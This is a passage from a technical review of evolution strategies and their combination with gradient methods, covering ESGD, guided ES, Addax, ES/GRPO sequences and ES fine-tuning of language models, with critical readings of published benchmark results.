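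G7 shows that lowering σ alone does not make ES gentler when ranks or z-scores fix the step length. It does not show that low noise is harmful when the step length suits it, or that ES cannot improve on SGD-trained weights. It is a small study of one artificial task with a single ES learning rate, and Kumaresan writes that other settings might work.

### The run that would settle it

Repeating G7 with α scaled in proportion to σ would settle what caused the damage. To keep the step at a tenth of the perturbation radius, α should be about 4.4σ, or 0.0044 at σ = 0.001 and 0.000044 at σ = 0.00001. If the loss then stays near its starting value, the long steps were the cause. If it still rises by several tenths of a nat, some property of the SGD-trained weights makes ES fail, which would support Kumaresan's wider conclusion.

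The loss would probably not fall much even if the step-length explanation is right. With 16 pairs and 557,000 weights, the cosine between the update and the true gradient is about 0.005, and on a surface that curves equally in all directions, 1,500 such updates achieve less than one exact gradient step. Testing whether ES can improve the warm start, rather than just preserve it, would require a far larger population or fewer trainable weights. Training only the router would be a good choice, because the top-k rule hides the router's gradient.

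The same arithmetic gives an initial α for any warm start. With z-scores and no 1/σ factor, a step of a tenth of the radius requires α = 0.1σ√N, which is 0.00055 for σ = 0.001 and 30 copies. Testing the current weights after each of the first ten or so updates, on enough questions to get a reliable average score, then shows whether the weights are keeping their initial performance. If the score drops, it is better to lower α first and keep σ fixed.

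## Combining evolution strategies and gradient steps in one schedule

A warm start runs one method and then the other on the same weights. ES and gradient steps can also take turns on a population of networks, train different parts of one network, or contribute to the same update. A hybrid is worth the extra complexity only if it beats the gradient method when both get the same computation and equally careful tuning, and few published comparisons match both.

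### A population that trains and then competes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Stochastic Gradient Descent for Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, train many networks by gradient descent and let them compete between training periods. Each generation of their method, ESGD, has three steps:

1. Give each network its own optimiser (a form of SGD, or Adam) with random settings, and train it for one or more epochs (passes through the training data). Undo any epoch that makes the loss worse.
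2. Create several times as many offspring. Each is the average of two networks' weights plus Gaussian noise, and better networks are more likely to become parents.
3. Score the networks and the offspring together. Fill 60% of the places in the next generation with the best, and the rest at random from the others.

The noise shrinks over the run, with σ = 0.01/k in generation k. The method is a classical ES, which uses scores to select survivors, not to weight the noise. The undo rule and the selection guarantee that the best loss in the population never rises, but this applies only to the loss used for selection, not to errors on new data.

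Cui and colleagues compared ESGD with a single well-tuned network, a population of the same size that trained without competing, and a version of ESGD without steps 2 and 3. The table gives test results for the network with the lowest selection loss. Lower is better for all results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word.

| Task | Single network | Population without competition | ESGD without steps 2 and 3 | ESGD |
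|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news, word error (%) | 17.4 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| Switchboard phone calls, word error (%) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| CallHome phone calls, word error (%) | 18.5 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10 images, error (%) | 8.34 | 8.24 | 8.49 | 7.52 |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 64.58 | 63.96 | 64.58 | 63.73 |

ESGD should be compared with a population trained without competition rather than with a single network, because it trained 100 networks on the speech tasks and 128 on CIFAR-10. The population without competition used nearly as much computation as ESGD; on CIFAR-10, scoring the offspring added only about 10% to the computation needed for training. Against that baseline, ESGD gained 0.7 percentage points on broadcast news, 0.4 on Switchboard, and 0.7 on CIFAR-10, with no gain on CallHome.

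The CIFAR-10 gain is probably a little overstated because Cui and colleagues tried several mixes of optimisers and chose one without a separate validation set. On Penn Treebank, every network started as a copy of a model that had already trained for 574 epochs, so the small gain comes from refining a finished model.

Steps 2 and 3 account for the improvement, since ESGD without them did no better than the plain population on most tasks. Removing both at once doesn't show whether the averaging, the noise or the selection matters most. In early generations the offspring were worse than almost all their parents, so nearly all the progress came from gradient descent. More offspring survived in later generations. Averaging could explain this pattern, because it often works well for networks that share a recent ancestor but usually gives a poor network when the parents are unrelated.

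*EvoRL* (2025), which presents a software framework for similar schemes in reinforcement learning, describes methods in which a gradient-trained policy learns from the experience of a whole population and guides the population in return. One such method, CEM-RL, applies gradient updates to half of the population in each round. In *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen (2025) combine neuroevolution with policy gradients on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. They report getting better policies while needing less simulation than with either method alone, though two games are a narrow test.

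### ES for the mask, SGD for the weights

A sparse network has most of its weights set to zero, which makes it smaller and faster to run. A mask records which weights to keep. Keeping or dropping a weight is a hard choice with no gradient, so Lenc and colleagues train the mask with ES and the weights with SGD, both in the same step:

1. Give each weight j a score l_j, and turn the scores into probabilities p_j = exp(l_j/τ) / Σ_c exp(l_c/τ), where τ controls how evenly the probabilities spread.
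2. Draw n masks. Each keeps a fixed number of weights, chosen at random according to p.
3. Run the network once with each mask on a mini-batch, and compute the loss and the gradient for the weights that the mask kept.
4. Average the gradients and take an SGD step on the weights.
5. Convert the losses to rank-based coefficients u_i and update l_j ← l_j + η Σ_i u_i m_ij (1 − p_j)/τ. Here m_ij is 1 if mask i kept weight j and 0 otherwise, and η is the learning rate for the scores.

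The finished network keeps the weights with the highest scores. Very few masks are enough. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network with half its weights removed, accuracy after 20,000 steps was 87.33% with 2 masks, 88.48% with 10 and 88.72% with 200. Lenc and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate randomly missing weights well, as they do in dropout, a common training technique that randomly deletes parts of the network.

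The main test was a text-to-speech network in which ES could mask 23.7 million weights. The baseline was pruning, which starts with all the weights and gradually removes the smallest. The full network's negative log-likelihood on recorded speech was 5.43 (lower is better). With 97% of the maskable weights removed, pruning reached 5.49 and the hybrid 5.64. When both methods had to keep or drop weights in blocks of 16, the gap was smaller, with pruning at 5.52 and the hybrid at 5.56, probably because ES then had a sixteenth as many scores to learn. Pruning also did better in all three comparisons on a smaller network.

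The hybrid also needs more computation, about n times as much for n masks as for one. On CIFAR-10, with nine masks on three GPUs, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of pruning. With one mask on each of eight GPUs, the text-to-speech runs were only about 9% slower.

The hybrid does not beat the gradient method at equal compute. Its advantage is that it can start sparse, whereas pruning must first fit the full network in memory. With 80% of the maskable weights missing from the first step, the hybrid reached 5.63, compared with 9.54 for a mask distribution that never learned.

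*ElasticZO* (2025) saves memory by training the early layers of an ordinary network with a zeroth-order method and the last few with backpropagation. The backward pass starts at the loss and can stop before it reaches the early layers, so the program doesn't have to store their intermediate results. The zeroth-order method still becomes less efficient as the number of weights it trains grows, so the split makes sense when memory is short.

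### Noise stretched along an approximate gradient

Sometimes an approximate gradient is easy to compute when the exact one takes too much compute or doesn't exist. For example, one can truncate backpropagation through a long simulation or replace a discrete choice with a smooth approximation. The resulting gradient can be biased, so following it may lead to the wrong weights. ES doesn't have this bias, but its gradient estimate is very noisy.

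Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, combine the two. They keep the last k approximate gradients and compute a matrix U whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. The noise then has covariance σ²Σ, with

Σ = (a/d) I + ((1 − a)/k) UUᵀ,

where d is the number of weights and a, between 0 and 1, divides the noise between the whole space and the guiding subspace. With a = 1 this is ordinary ES. The program never builds the large matrix Σ, because it can draw the noise as

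ε = σ√(a/d) z + σ√((1 − a)/k) Uz′,

with z and z′ standard Gaussian vectors of length d and k. P antithetic pairs then give the estimate

ĝ = (β / 2σ²P) Σ_i ε_i (L(θ + ε_i) − L(θ − ε_i)),

where β sets its length.

The average of this estimate is βΣ∇L instead of ∇L, so it is biased towards the guiding subspace. Because Σ never reverses a direction, the average step cannot point uphill on the loss. The estimate is biased but has much less variance, because the noise spans k directions instead of d.

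The best value of a depends on ρ, the length of the true gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length. For a loss that curves equally in all directions and a single pair with the best β, the error formula of Maheswaranathan and colleagues implies that one step removes a share 1/(d + 2) of the loss if the noise covers the whole space, and ρ²/(k + 2) if it stays in the subspace. With a million weights, k = 1 and ρ = 0.2, these shares are about 0.0001% and 1.3%. The best a is nearly always one of the extremes. It is 1 when ρ is below √(k/d) and 0 when ρ is above √((k + 4)/(d + 4)). These thresholds are 0.001 and 0.0022 in this example, so sampling along even a very poor approximate gradient reduces the loss more than sampling in all directions.

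The advantage fades during training. Once the weights have moved as far as the approximate gradients can take them, the remaining true gradient is nearly perpendicular to the subspace, and ρ falls towards zero. On random quadratic functions with a deliberately biased gradient, guided ES descended quickly at first and then continued as a random search. It outperformed ordinary ES, CMA-ES, and SGD using the biased gradient.

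Because ρ is usually unknown, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a = ½ and β = 2 in all their experiments. With one pair, a guided ES update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary ES update or a gradient step, so comparing the methods per update gives guided ES about twice the computation. There is no reason to use guided ES when the exact gradient can be computed with the usual amount of computation.

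A newer method finds a guiding subspace without any backward pass. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is a combination of the inputs the layer received, so noise perpendicular to all those inputs cannot change the output. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, therefore shape the noise for a layer with weight matrix W as

Ψ ∝ R C^(κ/2), with C = AAᵀ,

where R is a random matrix and the columns of A are the layer's inputs for the current batch. With κ = 0 this is ordinary noise. A larger κ concentrates the noise on the directions in which the inputs vary most, which lowers the variance and raises the bias. In their tests, agreement with the backpropagated gradient improved steadily up to κ = 1 and levelled off by about κ = 2.

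### Mixing the two gradients in one step

A simpler approach adds the two estimates together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Addax*, fine-tune language models with the step

θ ← θ − η (w g⁰z + (1 − w) g¹),

where g¹ is a backpropagated gradient, g⁰ is the slope that one antithetic pair measures along the random direction z, and w is the mixing weight. The memory that backpropagation needs grows with the length of the text, so Addax backpropagates through the short texts and uses the pair for the long ones.

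Addax completed all nine tasks with a model of 13 billion weights on one 40-gigabyte GPU. SGD that stored the whole gradient ran out of memory on all nine, and a version of SGD that updates each layer as soon as its gradient is computed ran out on three. Addax scored on average 14% higher than MeZO, the single-pair zeroth-order method, and ran 15 times as fast. It beat Adam on seven of the nine tasks, although Adam ran on five GPUs.

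The zeroth-order half probably contributes little information. If both estimates use the same data, the paper's theory gives the best weight on the zeroth-order estimate as w = K⁰/(K⁰ + dK¹), where K⁰ and K¹ are the numbers of examples behind the zeroth-order and first-order estimates and d is the number of model parameters. With equal batches and 13 billion parameters, w is below 10⁻¹⁰. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that mixing often improved accuracy even when memory was plentiful, and they describe the zeroth-order term as a regulariser. If so, the benefit comes from its randomness, and adding pure noise of the same length to the gradient should work as well.

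### ES and GRPO in turn on language models

Ba and colleagues tested ES followed by GRPO and GRPO followed by ES, giving each method half of the updates. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, and Pass@32 is the share of questions for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. GRPO alone usually raises Pass@1 more, while ES alone gives a higher Pass@32, so a sequence might combine the two strengths. The next section compares the two methods in detail.

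The table gives Pass@1 / Pass@32 in percent. The first three models trained on GSM8K for two epochs, and their scores are averages over GSM8K and five other tasks. The last, a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, trained on harder mathematics for one epoch, and its scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Original | GRPO | ES | ES, then GRPO | GRPO, then ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
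| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 | 42.3 / 80.0 | 42.1 / 79.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 | 46.7 / 76.5 | 46.6 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 | 60.8 / 82.0 | 60.4 / 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 | 52.3 / 79.2 | 51.6 / 78.2 |

Neither order beats both single methods on both measures for any model. Ba and colleagues point out that the sequences add new trade-offs, meaning results that no other method beats on both measures. Any result between the two single methods can meet that condition, so a stricter test is whether a sequence beats the straight line between them. Someone who has both the GRPO model and the ES model can reach every score on that line by sending some questions to one and the rest to the other. Training both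 models takes twice as much computation, so a sequence that only reaches the line still saves computation.

Most of the sequences lie within about half a point of that line. ES followed by GRPO on the reasoning model is the clearest success, with an average Pass@32 one point above the line, but that average depends on a few questions. On the 30-problem 2024 AIME, the sequence solved 23 problems within 32 attempts and GRPO alone solved 20. Without those three extra problems, the sequence's average Pass@32 would be lower than GRPO's. On four tasks outside mathematics, both sequences reached a Pass@32 of 89.8–89.9, compared with 89.0 for GRPO and 89.3 for ES, and their Pass@1 was at most half a point below GRPO's.

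The clearest failure is ES followed by GRPO on the Llama model, which had lower Pass@1 and Pass@32 than GRPO alone. This result is equally fragile, because it comes mainly from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Pass@32 on GPQA was 79.3, compared with 88.4 for GRPO. Random guessing would score almost 100, so the low score means the model kept repeating the same wrong choices, not that it knew less science. On the other five tasks, ES followed by GRPO matched GRPO's Pass@1 and beat its Pass@32 by 1.2 points.

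ES and GRPO used equal computation by the count that Ba and colleagues use. ES scored 32 copies per update with one forward pass per answer. GRPO wrote 8 answers per question, and each answer took two forward passes and a backward pass, which takes as much computation as two forward passes. If that count leaves out the pass that writes the answer, GRPO used about 25% more computation than ES.

The baselines are less reliable. GRPO used one learning rate for all three GSM8K models, and ES used one pair of σ and α throughout. The GRPO-only reasoning model is a checkpoint released by another group, so the most promising sequence has no GRPO baseline trained with the same code. The evidence supports running ES and GRPO in sequence as a reasonable compromise between Pass@1 and Pass@32, but not as a better use of the budget.

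### Which method goes first

Gradient steps should normally go first, because they make fast progress while the gradient is informative. In the previous section, 5,000 ES updates gave SGD no head start, while some robot controllers improved when ES followed PPO. ESSA, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, also starts with gradient steps. It trains adapters for a language model by gradient descent on worked examples, breaks each adapter into fixed directions and a short list of strengths, and then tunes only the strengths with CMA-ES. This leaves ES with few numbers to search, which is the setting where it works best. ESSA performed about as well as GRPO on mathematics in much less time.

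ES can go first when there is no useful gradient at the start, as with a hard routing choice, or when a large σ is needed to leave a poor region. Ba and colleagues also ran ES first in one ordering, but they started it from weights that gradient training had already produced.

### When to switch

Most schedules fix the time of the switch in advance. Ba and colleagues switched halfway through training, and Hirschowitz and Ramos somewhat later. According to *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), existing methods switch between families of optimisers once, at a fixed time, with hand-designed rules for what the second optimiser inherits from the first. The survey *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026) finds no method that adjusts the mix of zeroth-order and gradient information to the local shape of the loss.

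Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that switching from a biased gradient to ES could work nearly as well as guided ES if the switch comes at the right ρ. Comparing progress per forward pass gives a rough threshold. On a surface that curves equally in all directions, a gradient step makes ρ² of the possible progress using the compute of about three forward passes, while ES makes about 1/d per forward pass. ES is therefore more efficient when ρ falls below √(3/d). This threshold is about 0.0017 for a million weights, but about 0.1 if only 300 directions affect the score, as may be the case when fine-tuning a language model.

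A user can estimate ρ with forward passes alone:

1. Score one antithetic pair along the gradient, scaled to length 1, to measure the slope of the real score in that direction.
2. Score about 50 pairs along random Gaussian directions. The average of their squared slopes estimates the squared length of the true gradient.
3. Divide the slope from line 1 by the square root of the average from line 2.

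With 50 pairs, the estimated length of the gradient is accurate to about 10%, provided that scoring noise is small compared with the slopes.

The share of copies that beat the current model is a misleading signal because it can fall to zero while ES is still improving the model, as happened in the runs of Dailey and colleagues. A more reliable test is to save a checkpoint, run each method from there with the same amount of computation, and continue with the one that does better on new data.

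### What to do with the optimiser's state and σ

Plain ES has no optimizer state to transfer, but Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A z-scored ES update, before the learning rate is applied, is usually far larger than a backpropagated gradient. If Adam keeps its old averages when training switches to ES, its first step with the usual settings is about 14 times as long as its later ones. When training switches from ES to gradients, the averages still reflect the large ES updates, so Adam's steps are far too short, and the divisor takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Resetting Adam's averages and step counter at each switch avoids both problems.

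Guided ES needs extra care with Adam even when the schedule doesn't switch between methods. Its average update cannot point uphill, but that guarantee no longer holds once Adam rescales each weight's update separately.

The noise scale should fit the weights ES starts from, so a value from an earlier ES stage may be wrong after gradient steps have changed them. At the switch, σ and α therefore need the same checks as in any warm start. If ES comes first, reducing σ towards the end of its stage starts the gradient method closer to the real optimum. Cui and colleagues reduce their noise similarly, from 0.01 in the first generation to less than 0.001 in the fifteenth.

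## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

A user can alternate between ES and GRPO on one language model because both methods solve the same task. The user has a pretrained model, a set of questions and a checker, which is a program that scores finished answers. For a maths problem, the checker compares the final number with the known result, and for code it runs tests. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to raise the average score. There are no worked solutions for the model to imitate and no scores for intermediate steps, and the checker has no gradient.

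### Random tokens or random weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program picks one. The gradient-based methods need that pick to be random. One GRPO update works as follows:

1. The model writes G answers to a question, drawing each token at random according to its probability.
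2. The checker scores the answers. Answer i gets the advantage A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation), where R_i is its score and the mean and standard deviation cover the G answers.
3. For each token, the program computes the ratio q of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Backpropagation then raises the average of min(q·A_i, clip(q)·A_i), where clip(q) limits q to a narrow range around 1.

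Tokens from above-average answers become more likely, and clipping removes the incentive to change any probability too far in one update. Many versions also penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. PPO uses the same clipped objective but computes advantages with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final score.

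ES adds random noise to the model's weights. In the method of Qiu and colleagues, each perturbed copy of the model always picks the most probable token, so a single draw of noise determines all of that copy's answers. ES compares these copies over all the questions, whereas GRPO compares several answers from one model to the same question.

A method that samples tokens at random must spread one final score over 1,000 random choices when an answer is 1,000 tokens long. The variance argument from the section on choosing a method applies here, with tokens as the actions. With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question if all G answers get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If a model solves 0.7% of the questions, only about one in 18 groups of eight answers contains a correct one.

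Adding noise to the weights has the drawback that the search covers many dimensions. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, in which the difficulty of exploring in weight space grows with the square of the number of weights, while the difficulty of exploring in action space grows with the square of the action's dimension and the fourth power of the episode's length. This seemed to rule out ES for models with billions of weights. ES probably remains feasible because of the low-dimensional structure around pretrained weights, which the section on population size describes.

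### Gradient-free fine-tuning before 2025

MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, did perturb all the weights, but with only one antithetic pair per step:

θ ← θ − η · [L(θ + σz) − L(θ − σz)] / (2σ) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise, η is the learning rate and L is the loss on a batch of labelled examples. The method needs only about as much memory as running the model. Its loss measures the probability that the model gives to a known correct answer, so the two copies rescore the same text instead of writing their own. Ba and colleagues found that subtracting paired scores reduced the variance on a sentiment task of this kind, but not reliably when the copies wrote new answers to maths problems. A single pair is therefore a much weaker basis for reasoning tasks than for the classification tasks on which researchers usually tested MeZO.

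Other projects reduced the number of weights, as in the small CMA-ES searches in the first section. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues (2024) applied a genetic algorithm to about 9.5 million weights of a transformer, but it did worse than Adam.

ESSA, described in the previous section, is a more recent method of this type. Its small search space lets CMA-ES adapt the shape of the noise, which is impossible when searching over all of a language model's weights. But ES can only search along the adapter directions that gradient training on worked examples produced, so the user must have such examples.

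### The procedure for a whole model

Qiu and colleagues tune every weight without an adapter or a first phase of gradient training. For the Countdown puzzles, one update has six steps:

1. Draw 30 random seeds, one per copy, and divide them among the GPUs.
2. Go through the model one layer at a time. Generate the layer's noise from the copy's seed, multiply it by σ = 0.001, add it to the weights in place and delete the noise.
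3. Let the copy answer all 200 training questions, always choosing the most probable token, and average the checker's scores.
4. Regenerate the same noise, subtract it layer by layer, and continue with the next seed.
5. Convert the 30 average scores to z-scores.
6. For each layer and each seed, regenerate the noise, multiply it by α/30 times the copy's z-score, and add it to the weights. The learning rate α is 5 × 10⁻⁴.

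The run repeats this 500 times. The same σ, α and N served all seven models in the Countdown comparison.

The program restarts the random number generator from the same seed for every layer, so the noise in different layers of a copy is partly correlated. In preliminary tests, fully independent noise did not give significantly different results. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding and then subtracting the same number does not always return the exact original value, so anyone who reuses the procedure at that precision should occasionally check the restored weights against a saved copy.

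### Countdown

In a Countdown puzzle, the model might have to reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, which it can do with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent on 2,000 puzzles they had not trained on. The RL columns show the best result from each of two implementations. The first covers PPO and GRPO, with GRPO using groups of 8 or 30 answers. The second covers GRPO and Dr.GRPO, a variant that does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores and weights long answers differently.

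| Model | Before training | Best RL, first implementation | Best RL, second implementation | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
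| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES was ahead on every model, but the size of its lead depended on the RL implementation. Its average lead over the best RL run was 14.4 percentage points when only the first implementation was counted, and 7.0 points when the second was included. For the smallest Qwen model, the second implementation raised RL accuracy from 0.5% to 13.5%, which nearly closed the gap.

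Qiu and colleagues searched for the best RL settings separately for each experiment. For the first implementation, they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty per model and kept the best. They did no such search for ES. This favours RL, although four combinations are a small grid for a method that barely learned when the settings were slightly off. The search also means a user must do four RL runs to get one good model.

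ES scored 500 × 30 × 200, or 3 million, answers, and each RL run stopped at the same total. By the count that Ba and colleagues use, a GRPO answer takes about four times as much computation as an ES answer, so the ES runs used several times less computation.

Sparse rewards might explain ES's lead over GRPO, since most groups of answers from a weak model contain no correct one. But GRPO did no better on average with groups of 30 than with groups of 8, although larger groups contain a correct answer more often. ES's lead was also largest with the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, which already solved 10% of the puzzles.

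### ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mathematics

Qiu and colleagues also tried two puzzles that the original models almost never solved. In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns each input into its output. The researchers wrote the colours as digits and asked Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights to write a Python function that applies the rule. After 1,500 updates with 50 copies on 200 tasks, accuracy on 200 other tasks rose from 0.2% to 29.5%.

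The 3-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles rose from 2.5% to 69.5% according to the main results, and from 2% to 66.5% according to the appendix. Each of the 2,500 updates scored 32 copies of the model on all 800 training puzzles, for a total of 64 million answers, about 20 times as many as on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues did not run RL on Sudoku or ARC-AGI for comparison. They cite a 2025 report in which GRPO brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI, but that was a separate experiment.

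Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-weight model that had already seen a lot of mathematical text, on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection. They compared it with three strong published models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO. On five benchmarks, including olympiad problems, the ES model performed about as well as the RL models when each had a single attempt per problem.

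The ES result is probably somewhat too high because Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose saved versions of the model that scored well on the benchmarks themselves. They took one version after 336 updates, another after 192 because it was the best on MATH-500, and a third after 160 updates followed by 10 at half the learning rate. They write that this is standard practice, so the RL models may have the same advantage.

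### One attempt or many

Single-attempt accuracy, or Pass@1, is the right measure when a user reads one answer, but Pass@K matters more when a checker can pick out the correct answer from K attempts.

The next table shows results from Ba and colleagues' comparison of ES and GRPO at equal computation, on the mathematics tests closest to the training data. Each entry gives Pass@1 / Pass@32 in percent. The first three models were trained on GSM8K, and the last, a reasoning model, was trained on a harder set of mathematics problems.

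| Model and test | Original | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 70.3 / 96.4 | 78.1 / 95.3 | 73.2 / 96.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, GSM8K | 77.7 / 98.1 | 84.7 / 96.4 | 81.6 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, GSM8K | 91.8 / 98.0 | 92.3 / 97.4 | 91.0 / 98.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 80.9 / 98.0 | 84.8 / 96.8 | 83.2 / 98.2 |

GRPO had the best Pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) for every model, but ES had a better Pass@32 than GRPO. On MATH-500, the GRPO model failed all 32 attempts on 16 of the 500 problems, compared with 10 for the original model and 9 for the ES model. For the 7-billion-weight model, ES's Pass@1 was slightly below the original's.

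The three GSM8K models were also evaluated on five other tests. Across the 18 combinations of model and test, GRPO scored below the original model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 cases, while ES did so in five.

Ba and colleagues explain the GRPO result through entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. For a simplified policy, they cite the relation

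ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p_a, p_a A_a),

where H is the entropy, η the learning rate, p_a the probability of choice a and A_a its advantage. If likely choices tend to have positive advantages, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls. Correct answers that the model already prefers appear often in the samples, so GRPO reinforces them, while rare correct answers lose probability. During GSM8K training, the entropy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, dropped substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

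For ES, one answer from each of N different copies of a model is provably at least as likely to include a correct one as N answers from a single model with the same average accuracy. If two copies solve a question with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that at least one succeeds in one attempt each is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, compared with 0.75 for two attempts from a model that solves it half the time. But the user keeps only the central weights, so the advantage carries over only if the updated model reproduces the copies' success rates closely enough, which the proof assumes.

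In the concurrent paper *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on larger models. They trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K with ES and RL. RL was typically ahead at one attempt, the two methods were level at about two attempts, and ES led beyond that. With enough attempts, even the original Qwen2.5 models overtook their RL-trained versions, but they never overtook their ES-trained versions.

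They estimate Pass@K from n sampled answers, of which c are correct, as

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. Two correct answers among 128 give a Pass@32 of 0.44, so even rare successes count for a lot.

A method that hardly changes the model would also preserve its coverage, so Hayes and colleagues counted the questions that the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math model could answer only before training and those it could answer only after. The RL model is a published one that another group trained with Dr.GRPO.

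| Test | Newly solved, RL | Newly solved, ES | Newly failed, RL | Newly failed, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Olympiad Bench | 33 | 56 | 49 | 15 |
| Minerva | 16 | 22 | 40 | 6 |

Because the answers are random samples, chance alone would turn some failures into successes and about as many successes into failures. On Olympiad Bench and Minerva, the ES model gained about four times as many questions as it lost, so ES training improved the model. The RL model lost more questions than it gained on all three tests. On more than a quarter of the questions it newly failed, it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

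When no checker is available, a program can still collect many answers and return the most common one. With enough answers per question, the ES model also beat the RL model on all three tests using this method. On two of them, the RL model did worse than the original model.

ES could optimise Pass@K directly by scoring each perturbed copy of the model on whether any of its K answers is correct. The training loop would not change, because ES does not need the score's gradient, but each evaluation would take K times as many answers. Hayes and colleagues propose this but have not tested it.

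### Agents that act over many steps

A language model agent reads the state of a website or the output of a tool, chooses an action, and repeats this until the task ends, often receiving a reward only then. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic ESOpt* that ES should perform better relative to RL as the number of steps grows.

Their controlled test is a Sudoku that the agent fills in one cell per turn. Boards with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells need at least that many turns, and the agent gets a reward only for a complete solution. They trained Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights on 32 boards of each length and tested it on 32 others. Their version of ES shrinks the noise over T updates according to

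σ_t = σ_T + (σ_0 − σ_T)(1 + cos(πt/T))/2,

from a starting value σ_0 to a final value σ_T above zero. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 GB |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 89.4 GB |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 58.9 GB |
| ES, fixed σ | 85.4 | 55.2 | 42.7 | 8.4 GB |
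| ES, shrinking σ | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 | 8.4 GB |

PPO was best at 5 cells, GRPO at 10 and ES at 15, which fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Each figure averages three evaluations on the same 32 boards, so the 12.5-point lead at 15 cells is 12 more successes in 96 attempts. With a fixed σ, ES solved only two more than GRPO, so most of the lead comes from the σ schedule.

The variance argument does not explain the crossover well either. It depends on the number of random choices, and each token is one. A single-turn maths solution can contain thousands of tokens, yet GRPO has the better Pass@1 on those problems. The number of choices that decide the outcome probably matters more. In a 15-cell Sudoku, one wrong entry in any turn can ruin the attempt, and the reward does not show which entry was wrong.

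When Zheng and colleagues let σ shrink to zero, success at 15 cells fell to 28.1%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but their update rule suggests another cause. It uses z-scores and a constant α, so a run keeps taking full-length steps even when the score differences are mostly luck (see the section on very low noise). Anyone who uses such a schedule should lower α together with σ.

The best-supported result is that ES saves memory, since it needed no more than running the model does. At 15 cells, ES and GRPO used similar amounts of computation, but ES took 9.4 hours and GRPO took 19.0 on the same four GPUs.

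Zheng and colleagues then trained the same model to use a Python interpreter for mathematics and a text recognition tool for questions about scanned documents. ES used 16 copies and about half as much computation as GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four attempts per question.

| Method | Held-out training-type maths | AIME 2026 | Document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.0 | 55.8 | 40.3 |
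| GRPO | 68.8 | 58.3 | 48.0 |
| ES | 76.8 | 70.8 | 52.5 |

AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, but ES's lead is similar on the 100 held-out maths problems. ES scored higher on a single attempt, unlike in the single-turn tests of Ba and colleagues. On AIME, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved within four attempts from 86.7% to 76.7%, while ES raised it to 96.7%.

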